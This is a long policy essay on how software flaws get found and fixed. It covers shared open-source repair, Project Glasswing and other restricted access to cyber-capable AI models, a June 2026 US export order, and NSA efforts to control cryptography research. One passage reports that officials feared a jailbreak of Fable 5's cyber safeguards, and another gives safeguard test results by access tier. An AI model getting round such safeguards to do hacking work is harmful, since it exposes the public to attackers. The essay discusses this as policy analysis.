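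Proofs need less central coordination than patches do. A maintainer who receives a patch from a stranger has to trust the stranger or read the code closely, but anyone can verify a proof by running a proof checker. A shared body could still choose which libraries to verify first and pay to keep the proofs up to date. It would also need people to review the statement of each property, because a proof can be valid but establish the wrong property.

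### One fix for everyone, and one failure

Brian Fox of Sonatype points out that thousands of organisations can depend on a single component, so one fix to the original project can reduce the risk for all of them. Such dependence also worried Dan Geer and six colleagues, who argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture. Nearly every desktop computer ran Windows, so a single flaw could bring down most of them at once. They wanted governments to use a wider range of systems and Microsoft to make its products work better with rivals' products.

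Suppose 1,000 organisations use the same library, and attackers have a 10% chance each year of exploiting a serious flaw in it before anyone can patch. On average they hit 100 organisations a year, but when they succeed they hit all 1,000 at once. If the organisations were divided among ten unrelated libraries with the same risk, the average would still be 100. At least one attack would succeed in about two years out of three, but all ten libraries would almost never fail in the same year. Geer and his colleagues worried about the failure that hits everyone, because nobody is left to help with the recovery.

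Critics such as Marcus Ranum, who designed some of the first commercial firewalls, thought the argument was overstated. Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, acknowledged when he and Ranum revisited the dispute in 2010 that diversity is also expensive, because an organisation that runs several systems needs people who understand each of them. In the example, pooling the money for ten libraries might cut the risk in a single shared one from 10% to 2%. Attackers would then hit an average of 20 organisations a year instead of 100, although a successful attack on the shared library would still hit just as many at once.

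Refusing to share repairs to open-source libraries would not create the diversity that Geer wanted. Banks already depend on "strikingly common" components and versions, according to OSERA's founders. If each bank patched its own private copy of the image library, the copies would have different fixes but share the original's undiscovered flaws. A flaw found in one copy would probably exist in most of the others, and each bank would have to repair it separately. Diversity requires independently written libraries, and few companies will pay to develop an alternative to a free one.

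Shared repair introduces some new common points of failure. If one AI system writes most of the patches, it may repeat the same mistake in all of them, and a second copy of the same model is a poor reviewer. Taking over abandoned projects, as Akrites has promised to do for critical ones, also concentrates trust. In 2024 a developer discovered that someone using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years winning over the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression library, and had then hidden a back door in it. Akrites can vet its engineers better than a volunteer can vet a stranger, but an impostor who got through would have access to many projects instead of one.

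A faulty fix can do damage without any attacker. On 19 July 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of them first and waited, it might have crashed 85,000. But when an update fixes a published flaw, waiting leaves machines exposed. If a machine has a 5% chance of being attacked each day, a three-day wait gives it a 14% chance of being attacked before it gets the fix.

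An embargo allows some of this testing to happen before attackers can study the patch. Athena's members run the repaired libraries in large and varied systems for up to 30 days before disclosure, and may notice that a fix breaks something before anyone else uses it. Outsiders have to wait for the patch, but would then get a better one, provided that members report the faults they find and Chainguard passes the corrections on to the public project.

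## Deciding who may use the strongest models first

Athena's members get repaired libraries up to a month before everyone else. AI companies have begun to offer a head start at an earlier stage, by letting selected defenders use a powerful model before the public can. The defenders can then find and repair flaws while attackers still have weaker tools. Restricted access of this kind is a strong form of central control. Gold Eagle can't stop a finder from going straight to a vendor, but a company that runs a model can refuse to let someone use it, and a government can order the company to refuse.

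### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started the best-known scheme on 7 April 2026, after developing Claude Mythos Preview. It judged this general-purpose model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), this ability came from the model's skill at coding and reasoning, so other companies that improve their coding models can expect the same. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. In the video software FFmpeg, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

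Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

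On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose them mainly because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

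Anthropic's first progress report in May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), put the partners' total at more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a later count of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That count came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be at least five times higher.

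It is much harder to say how many of these flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's public ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic itself reports, so outsiders can't see what Microsoft or Cisco repair in their own products. Anthropic's open-source scanning had found about 5,500 verified flaws by October, roughly 4% of the combined total. As of May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported to them (14%), and by November they had patched about one in eight of all those reported. These rates are probably a poor guide to the other 96%, because companies can assign paid staff to their own code. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic scanning product that then ran on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

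VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the most critical account of the results. Patrick Garrity, who wrote it, could attribute 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers would also exploit few flaws if vendors fixed them in time, and a CVE count leaves out most of what partners repair privately.

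Garrity also noticed that duplicates in the ledger had risen from two to more than 1,600 in two months, and took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the rise suggests poor bookkeeping more than rediscovery by outsiders.

### From a closed list to applications

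OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started with a wider group. OpenAI checks who its users are and gives verified defenders more help with defensive work, but still restricts more dangerous requests. The technology site Neowin contrasts this with Glasswing, noting that Anthropic limited Mythos to a few companies while OpenAI opened a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of developers.

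OpenAI was more cautious with the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses far fewer requests. The Decoder reports that it performed roughly as well as Mythos in tests of cyberattack skills. As with Mythos, only a small group of users had access at first, in this case vetted defenders of critical infrastructure.

Anthropic has meanwhile moved towards verifying applicants. In June it released Fable 5, a public model closely related to Mythos. If a user asks Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities, an older, weaker model answers instead, according to teiss, a security news site. Since August, corporate customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model their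 own instructions, such as telling it to write an exploit.

In October Anthropic began taking applications for three levels of direct access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the levels as a way to match access to a team's work. Defense Access covers jobs such as investigating break-ins and checking whether a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, and Glasswing's existing members moved to it.

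Anthropic tested the safeguards on 50 cyber tasks using its model Claude Opus 5.5. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. At that level, Anthropic depends on checking applicants and spotting misuse afterwards. Defense Access is safer, but may hinder a defender who needs to exploit a flaw to confirm it.

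### The government's voluntary framework

The third section of the executive order that set up the clearinghouse deals with access to models. It requires officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other national security officials, then decides which models are strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) notes that agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers.

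binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, quotes the three steps in that framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners. The government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use.

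A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The length matters because rival developers keep working while the government tests. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, a 30-day wait would use up 14% to 25% of the time defenders could have had, and a 90-day wait would use up 43% to 75%.

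The government can use the wait to defend its own networks. But the NSA, which decides whether a model qualifies, also collects flaws for spying. If an agency used the 30 days to look for flaws, it could find them before vendors could search their own products with the same model. The equities process and the rules of use it agreed with the developer would then determine whether it had to disclose them.

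Developers don't have to take part. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a passage stating that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing. Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to let the government examine their models.

Anthropic has since described only in general terms how it chooses partners with the government. In August it said it was expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government" and concentrating on protectors of critical infrastructure with strict security controls. This resembles the order's third step, but doesn't settle who decides when the company and the government disagree. They had already disagreed in June, before the voluntary framework was due, and the government used a compulsory power instead.

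### The June export-control order

Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic then needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or let any foreign person use them, anywhere in the world. The law firm calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI model access.

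The order made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign employees (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic had no easy way to sort users by nationality, so late that Friday it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a complete shutdown of the company's newest models. Glasswing's partners also lost Mythos 5, but older public models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

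The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Anthropic said the order cited "national security authorities". The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports Anthropic's explanation that officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from doing certain cyber work. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position.

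If that account is complete, the order was a poor fit for the problem. A jailbreak would let any member of the public use Fable 5 for hacking, so there was a case for withdrawing that model until Anthropic had repaired the safeguards. But an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the order would have left American criminals with access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards also does not explain why vetted defenders had to lose Mythos 5. The government may have had other reasons that it kept secret.

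The Commerce Department restored access in stages. It first authorised release to specific trusted partners, and Red Hot Cyber (2026) reports that critical American organisations regained Mythos 5. The department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

Glasswing's partners verified an average of about 1,100 flaws a day between April and July, so at that rate they would have verified about 20,000 in 18 days. The actual loss was probably smaller, because partners could use other models and many still had earlier findings to repair. The damage to trust may last longer. President Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, and ten days later his administration required a licence under a different law. Companies will remember that when they decide whether to show the government an unreleased model.

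### How long a head start lasts

A head start ends when attackers can use a model as good as the restricted one. It doesn't necessarily end when another company builds such a model, because that company may restrict access too, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5-Cyber. But a jailbreak can end the head start suddenly, even if no one builds a new model.

In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without adequate safeguards. That would give defenders until between December 2026 and June 2027. AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind implies less time. On that estimate, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between early August and early November 2026, or later if open models don't repeat the latest jumps in ability. Publicly available models could already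 find some of the same flaws in May, so some of the advantage was never exclusive.

How much defenders gain from that time depends on how fast they make repairs. Suppose a team finds flaws at a steady rate throughout a head start of L days, and each open flaw has the same chance of being fixed on any given day, so that repairs take m days on average. By the end, the team will have fixed this share of what it found:

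1 − (m/L)(1 − e^(−L/m)).

| Average repair time | Four-month head start | Seven-month head start | One-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 75% | 86% | 92% |
| 90 days | 45% | 61% | 76% |
| One year | 15% | 24% | 37% |

A team that needs 30 days per repair completes about four repairs in four months, as many as a team that needs 90 days completes in a year. Cutting the repair time to a third therefore helps about as much as tripling the head start, and it doesn't depend on what rival AI companies do.

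Mozilla made 271 fixes in one Firefox release, which suggests that it belongs near the top of the table. Many open-source projects look closer to the bottom. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws that had already been patched. Of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 86% were still open.

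The table can make a head start look more useful than it is, for two reasons. Fixing 75% of the flaws may reduce the risk by much less than 75%, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw. The percentages also include patches that have been written but not yet installed. Because attackers can study a published patch, a vendor that releases hundreds of fixes to customers who patch slowly may make those customers less safe for a while.

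Anthropic also released three stronger models, Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, within about seven months of Mythos Preview. Each new model can find flaws that the last one missed, while vendors are still working through the earlier findings. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new programme for infrastructure and open-source software in October, it acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

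The evidence supports giving early access to the strongest models to organisations that own their code and can repair it quickly. The evidence for giving volunteer maintainers a longer list of flaws is much weaker. They need help with repairs first, and Anthropic seems to have accepted this, since in August it set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software.

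### Who gets chosen

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the best tools. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use Mythos Preview from the first day, while a smaller competitor had to explain to its customers why it could not.

Anthropic can reasonably defend restricting access for the first few months. If the aim is to protect the most people before attackers catch up, most of the first users will be large companies, because their software is so widely used. A small group is also easier to vet and monitor. These reasons weaken the longer the restriction lasts. Once Anthropic's rivals have similar models, excluding a capable defender does little to stop attackers, but it still protects the companies that got access early.

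Small defenders have gained some access since then. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview or were about to get it, at most one in a thousand of those that would need such tools. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can now apply as individuals, and Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days. Mythos Preview cost $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that it read, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* now lists a starting price of $8. A rural hospital with two IT staff still can't do much with a model that writes exploits. The August arrangement, in which a security product runs the model for the hospital, will probably help it more, though the hospital will often be buying that product from a company that had early access.

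Foreign defenders have a different problem, which is that the US government can cut off their access. Glasswing includes organisations in more than 15 countries, but in June Washington cut all of them off from Mythos 5 with a single letter and no warning. The United States has good reason to keep such a model from hostile spy services, but a European power company can't plan its defences around a tool it may suddenly lose. It would be sensible to keep a second model available, even a weaker one.

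Government involvement in choosing partners also worries American companies. The news article *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* raises the possibility that the government could favour some companies over others, though the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the order doesn't define the criteria for trusted partners, although early access could give the chosen companies a commercial advantage. Without published criteria, a company that the government turns down can't tell whether it failed a security check or displeased someone in the White House. Similarly, a developer that disputes the "covered frontier model" label can't show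 outsiders the test results, because the tests are classified.

Anthropic has published some of its criteria for choosing partners: how many people an attack could affect, how many other organisations rely on the code, and whether the applicant can keep its access secure. In April it also suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be best placed to do this work. Such a body could publish the criteria, give reasons for refusals and hear appeals without revealing undisclosed flaws. It would also have less to gain commercially than an AI company choosing among its own customers.

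The head-start argument implies that selectors should also consider how quickly an applicant repairs the flaws it finds. Suppose one vendor's software serves 100 million people and its average repair takes a year, while another's serves 20 million and its average repair takes 30 days. With a four-month head start, the first would fix 15% of its flaws and the second 75%. Multiplying these shares by the number of users gives about 15 million for each, so on this crude measure the two vendors have equal claims to early access. The larger vendor could improve its claim by hiring more people to repair flaws, and a selector could check its progress before giving it the next model.

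## Keeping dangerous findings secret: the case of cryptography

AI companies restrict access to their models so that defenders can find flaws before attackers do. In December 2026, news organisations reported that the NSA, which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked these companies to stop looking for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them.

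A weakness in the mathematics behind an encryption method is much harder to repair than a mistake in a program. RSA, a method that protects much of the internet, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product takes far too long. If somebody found a fast way to recover them, every program that uses RSA would be insecure, however carefully it was written. Everyone would have to switch to a method based on different mathematics. Both ends of a connection must support the new method before either can drop the old one, and some equipment has the old one built into its chips. Even after the switch, an eavesdropper who had stored old messages could read them.

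### What is known about the December dispute

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

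Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government promptly and were withholding their methods and the exact dates. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. Both now plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

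The evidence for a pause in research is weaker because it comes from unnamed people. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a 3 December report in *The New York Times* that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the work and leave anything further to a small team coordinating with the agency. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had paused too. Its two sources said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for people doing such work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported the request but could not tell whether every company had complied.

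On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against*, 2026). DiMolfetta notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause, though its statement sounds like a denial. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming government control when he said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided to set the rules for this research.

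Nobody has said publicly which methods are affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem covers RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most web connections. The amount of computation an attack would need is also secret, and it matters more than anything else for deciding how fast to move. Cutting the time needed to break a key from a trillion years to a billion would be a major mathematical result but of no practical use to a spy. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

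Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, distinguishes keeping a finding secret from halting the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that finders should disclose carefully when defenders need time to prepare. But she argues that slowing research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that people trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried and failed to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument approvingly in their joint statement, which is odd if both had stopped the research.

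Anthropic had published other attacks in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack put any system in production at risk, so publishing them did not harm defenders, and it spared them from adopting HAWK and then having to replace it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing new methods anyway.

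### Reviewing papers before publication

The NSA has tried to control cryptographic research before. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. The following year an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, that authors who presented such work at an international conference might break arms export law. The agency said Meyer had acted alone. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself, because a professor could better withstand a court case.

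In 1978 the government placed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, meaning he could be imprisoned for discussing his invention. It withdrew the order within about two months, after he and his university protested. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an arrangement that academics would accept, and the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to design one.

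The group proposed a voluntary system in 1981. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA, which would reply quickly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. The author could still publish even if the committee advised against it. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the NSA had not shown that publication did any harm.

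Some authors did send in their papers. The NSA objected to few of them and had trouble keeping those few secret. In 1989, at the agency's request, Xerox held back a paper on fast encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Outside reviewers already had copies, and one gave the paper to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Foreign authors were even harder to control. In 1987 the US Patent Office imposed secrecy on an invention by three Israeli researchers, but they had already described it at conferences abroad, and the office had to back down within days. One of Reuters' sources now fears something similar, that non-American cryptographers will lose access to their own work because the United States has classified it.

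The review probably delayed a few papers, but it placed little burden on researchers because it remained voluntary. It fell out of use as the field grew and spread to other countries.

Secrecy lasted much longer when the discoverers wanted it. In 1974 IBM's designers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack a cipher by comparing how it scrambles pairs of similar messages. To resist this attack, they strengthened the cipher that became the American standard, DES, and they kept the technique secret at the NSA's request. Academics published it only around 1990. DES users were safe from the attack for those 16 years because their cipher already contained the remedy, but designers elsewhere did not know what to guard against, and the Japanese cipher FEAL proved very weak against it. By contrast, Clifford Cocks of the British agency GCHQ devised a method equivalent to RSA in 1973,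 and outsiders reinvented it four years later. Two cases can't establish a rate of rediscovery, particularly since the record omits secrets that never came out.

### Export rules and the Clipper chip

American law treated encryption software as a weapon, and for much of the 1990s companies could generally export it only with 40-bit keys. Such a key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez tried them on spare workstations and broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days. Every extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys allowed inside the United States would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long.

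The export rules kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products abroad for several years, which presumably helped American eavesdroppers, but people who went looking for it could still get it. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread overseas soon after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export, and scanned it back into computers in Europe. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

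Some of the damage appeared only in 2015, when researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" RSA keys of the 1990s. In an attack called FREAK, an attacker on the network could trick a browser and a website into using such a key, then break it with about $100 of rented computing. Americans were exposed too, 15 years after the export rules had stopped serving any purpose.

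The NSA designed the Clipper chip of 1993 to give telephone calls strong encryption while preserving government access. The chip used a secret cipher called Skipjack. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a field containing that call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves, decrypt the field and listen to the call.

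In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the Clipper chip's system for giving police access to encryption keys. A receiving chip checked the field used for police access with a 16-bit checksum, so a field of random numbers had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze's equipment took about 42 minutes on average to find one that passed, after which two people could use the cipher without giving the police a usable key. Few people outside the government bought the devices, and the government had abandoned the plan by 1996. Clipper seems to have prevented very little, since criminals could buy something else. Because its design was secret, outsiders could not test it until the government had committed to it.

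### Dual_EC_DRBG and the elliptic-curve seeds

Encryption needs random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 the standards agency NIST approved a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. In outline, the generator holds a secret number s and computes sP and sQ, which are s copies of each point added together. A coordinate of sP becomes the next secret number, and a coordinate of sQ, with 16 bits removed, becomes the output.

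Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take one output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits and recover sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which reveals the next secret number and so everything the generator will produce from then on. Working out d from the published points is infeasible, but whoever chose the points could have picked d first. The NSA supplied P and Q and did not explain where they came from.

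Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, yet NIST left the generator in its standard. In 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated the NSA had deliberately weakened it. Reuters then reported that the company RSA Security had received $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in one of its products. RSA Security denied knowingly weakening anything. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. The NSA has never admitted to knowing d, though its research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that the agency's continued support for the generator after 2007 had been "regrettable".

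Outsiders can't tell what intelligence the generator produced, if any, but some of the harm is public. Juniper, which makes network equipment, used the generator with its own value of Q. In 2012 an intruder secretly replaced that value, and could then presumably read traffic that Juniper's customers believed was private. Changing this one constant had made a design that supposedly only the NSA could exploit useful to somebody else. Juniper did not announce the change until December 2015.

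The affair also made people more suspicious of other numbers the NSA had supplied. The elliptic curves in a standard adopted in 2000 each come from a "seed", a long number that a scrambling function turns into part of the curve's equation. The function prevented the NSA from choosing a curve directly. But if the agency knew of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a billion, it could have found such a curve by trying about a billion seeds. Nobody outside the agency could check whether it had done this, because it had not explained how the seeds were chosen.

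In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had worked out the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds in under half an hour. According to Anthropic, they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. People had been searching for a joke phrase that an NSA employee remembered. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and wrote about it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026).

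A backdoor in the curves is much less plausible if the seeds came from a clock, because a clock leaves little room to search for a weak curve. Assuming it counted whole seconds, a year would give only about 32 million starting values, and a weakness common enough to turn up in that many attempts would probably have been found during 26 years of public study. The seeds' origin doesn't prove that elliptic curves in general are sound, and Prince's advice suggests that the weaknesses disclosed in December may affect them. But Anthropic's finding does suggest that the NSA protected nothing by staying silent about the seeds, and that its silence gave people a reason to distrust the standard for decades, though nobody has shown a backdoor in it and a note explaining the seeds would have been enough to prevent the distrust.

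### How long the secret can last

Keeping a cryptographic weakness secret makes sense if few other people can find it, if users can replace the affected method before someone else finds the weakness, and if whoever keeps the secret does not want to exploit it.

Few organisations can find such weaknesses now, but the number that can is growing. Researchers at two companies separately found weaknesses in recent months. The companies have not said whether they found any of the same ones, but if they did, rediscovery has already happened. The work may also be quick. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the attack on HAWK took the model about 60 hours. The public warnings also help rivals, who now know there is something to find and roughly where to look.

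Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones vary. One of Reuters' sources mentioned 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, quotes an estimate of six to nine months and expects about 12. If American companies had the findings by October 2026, when Anthropic reportedly stopped, a Chinese laboratory could match them between January and October 2027, depending on the estimate. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". Mowshowitz replies that governments have restricted mathematics for decades, and that even a short delay is worth having if breaking the cryptography would do enough harm.

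Replacement is unlikely to be finished by then, although NIST published its main post-quantum standards in August 2024. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic it handled already used post-quantum protection against eavesdroppers who store messages to read later. Digital signatures, which prove that a website or a software update is genuine, are further behind. A common elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes long, while the smallest in NIST's main replacement is 2,420, and many protocols and small devices have trouble with the extra length. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA had already set a deadline of 1 January under its own migration rules. NIST's 2024 draft plan gave other users until 2035 to stop using RSA and elliptic curves.

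Publishing a weakness does not guarantee a quick replacement either. In 2004, Chinese researchers showed that they could produce two files with the same MD5 fingerprint, which undermined signatures based on MD5. Eight years later, the spying program Flame used this kind of weakness to pass itself off as a genuine Microsoft update. Anthropic and OpenAI can switch quickly because they run their own systems and know how serious the findings are. A water company has only a general warning and will probably take much longer. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA's guidance tells operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. The guidance gives these operators something to act on without revealing an attack.

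For confidential data, the cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple test. If information must stay secret for x years and replacing the encryption takes y years, its owner is in trouble whenever

x + y > z,

where z is the number of years until somebody can break the old method. A hospital whose records must stay private for 20 years, and which needs three years to switch, is safe only if the old method survives for 23. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Withholding an attack can increase z, so it has some value even if replacement is late, but a few months' delay won't do much for records that must stay private for decades.

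Withholding the details for a fixed period therefore seems reasonable. Halting the research is harder to defend, because it leaves defenders unsure what will break next and rivals do not have to stop. Mowshowitz adds that if models keep improving during a pause, many discoveries could arrive at once when somebody resumes. A pause does leave less for spies to steal, and VandeHei reports that such theft was one of the government's fears. But a spy could steal the model instead and use it to do the research. Better security around the models would address both dangers and let the companies keep testing the post-quantum methods that everyone is about to adopt. Open testing has already caught one bad candidate. In 2022 two Belgian researchers took about an hour on an ordinary computer to break SIKE, an alternate candidate that NIST had advanced to a fourth round of evaluation.

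The NSA has an interest in the weaknesses because they could help it read foreign messages. In December it publicly urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods at once, and VandeHei reports that it issued this warning sooner than the companies expected. That counts in its favour and is very different from promoting Dual_EC_DRBG. But a rule giving the NSA the first look at every significant finding would let it use some of them before anyone else knew about them. The equities process for ordinary flaws at least includes other departments, whereas Reuters could not establish who would supervise the proposed rules or whether they would be binding.

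The 1981 study group's committee was a partial answer because the NSA chose fewer than half of its members. A modern version could include cryptographers from allied countries and set a date for publishing each finding unless the committee votes to keep it secret longer. NIST would be a natural host because it has no code-breaking mission, though after Dual_EC_DRBG it would need enough cryptographers of its own to be able to disagree with the NSA.

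## Catalogues and networks without a single centre

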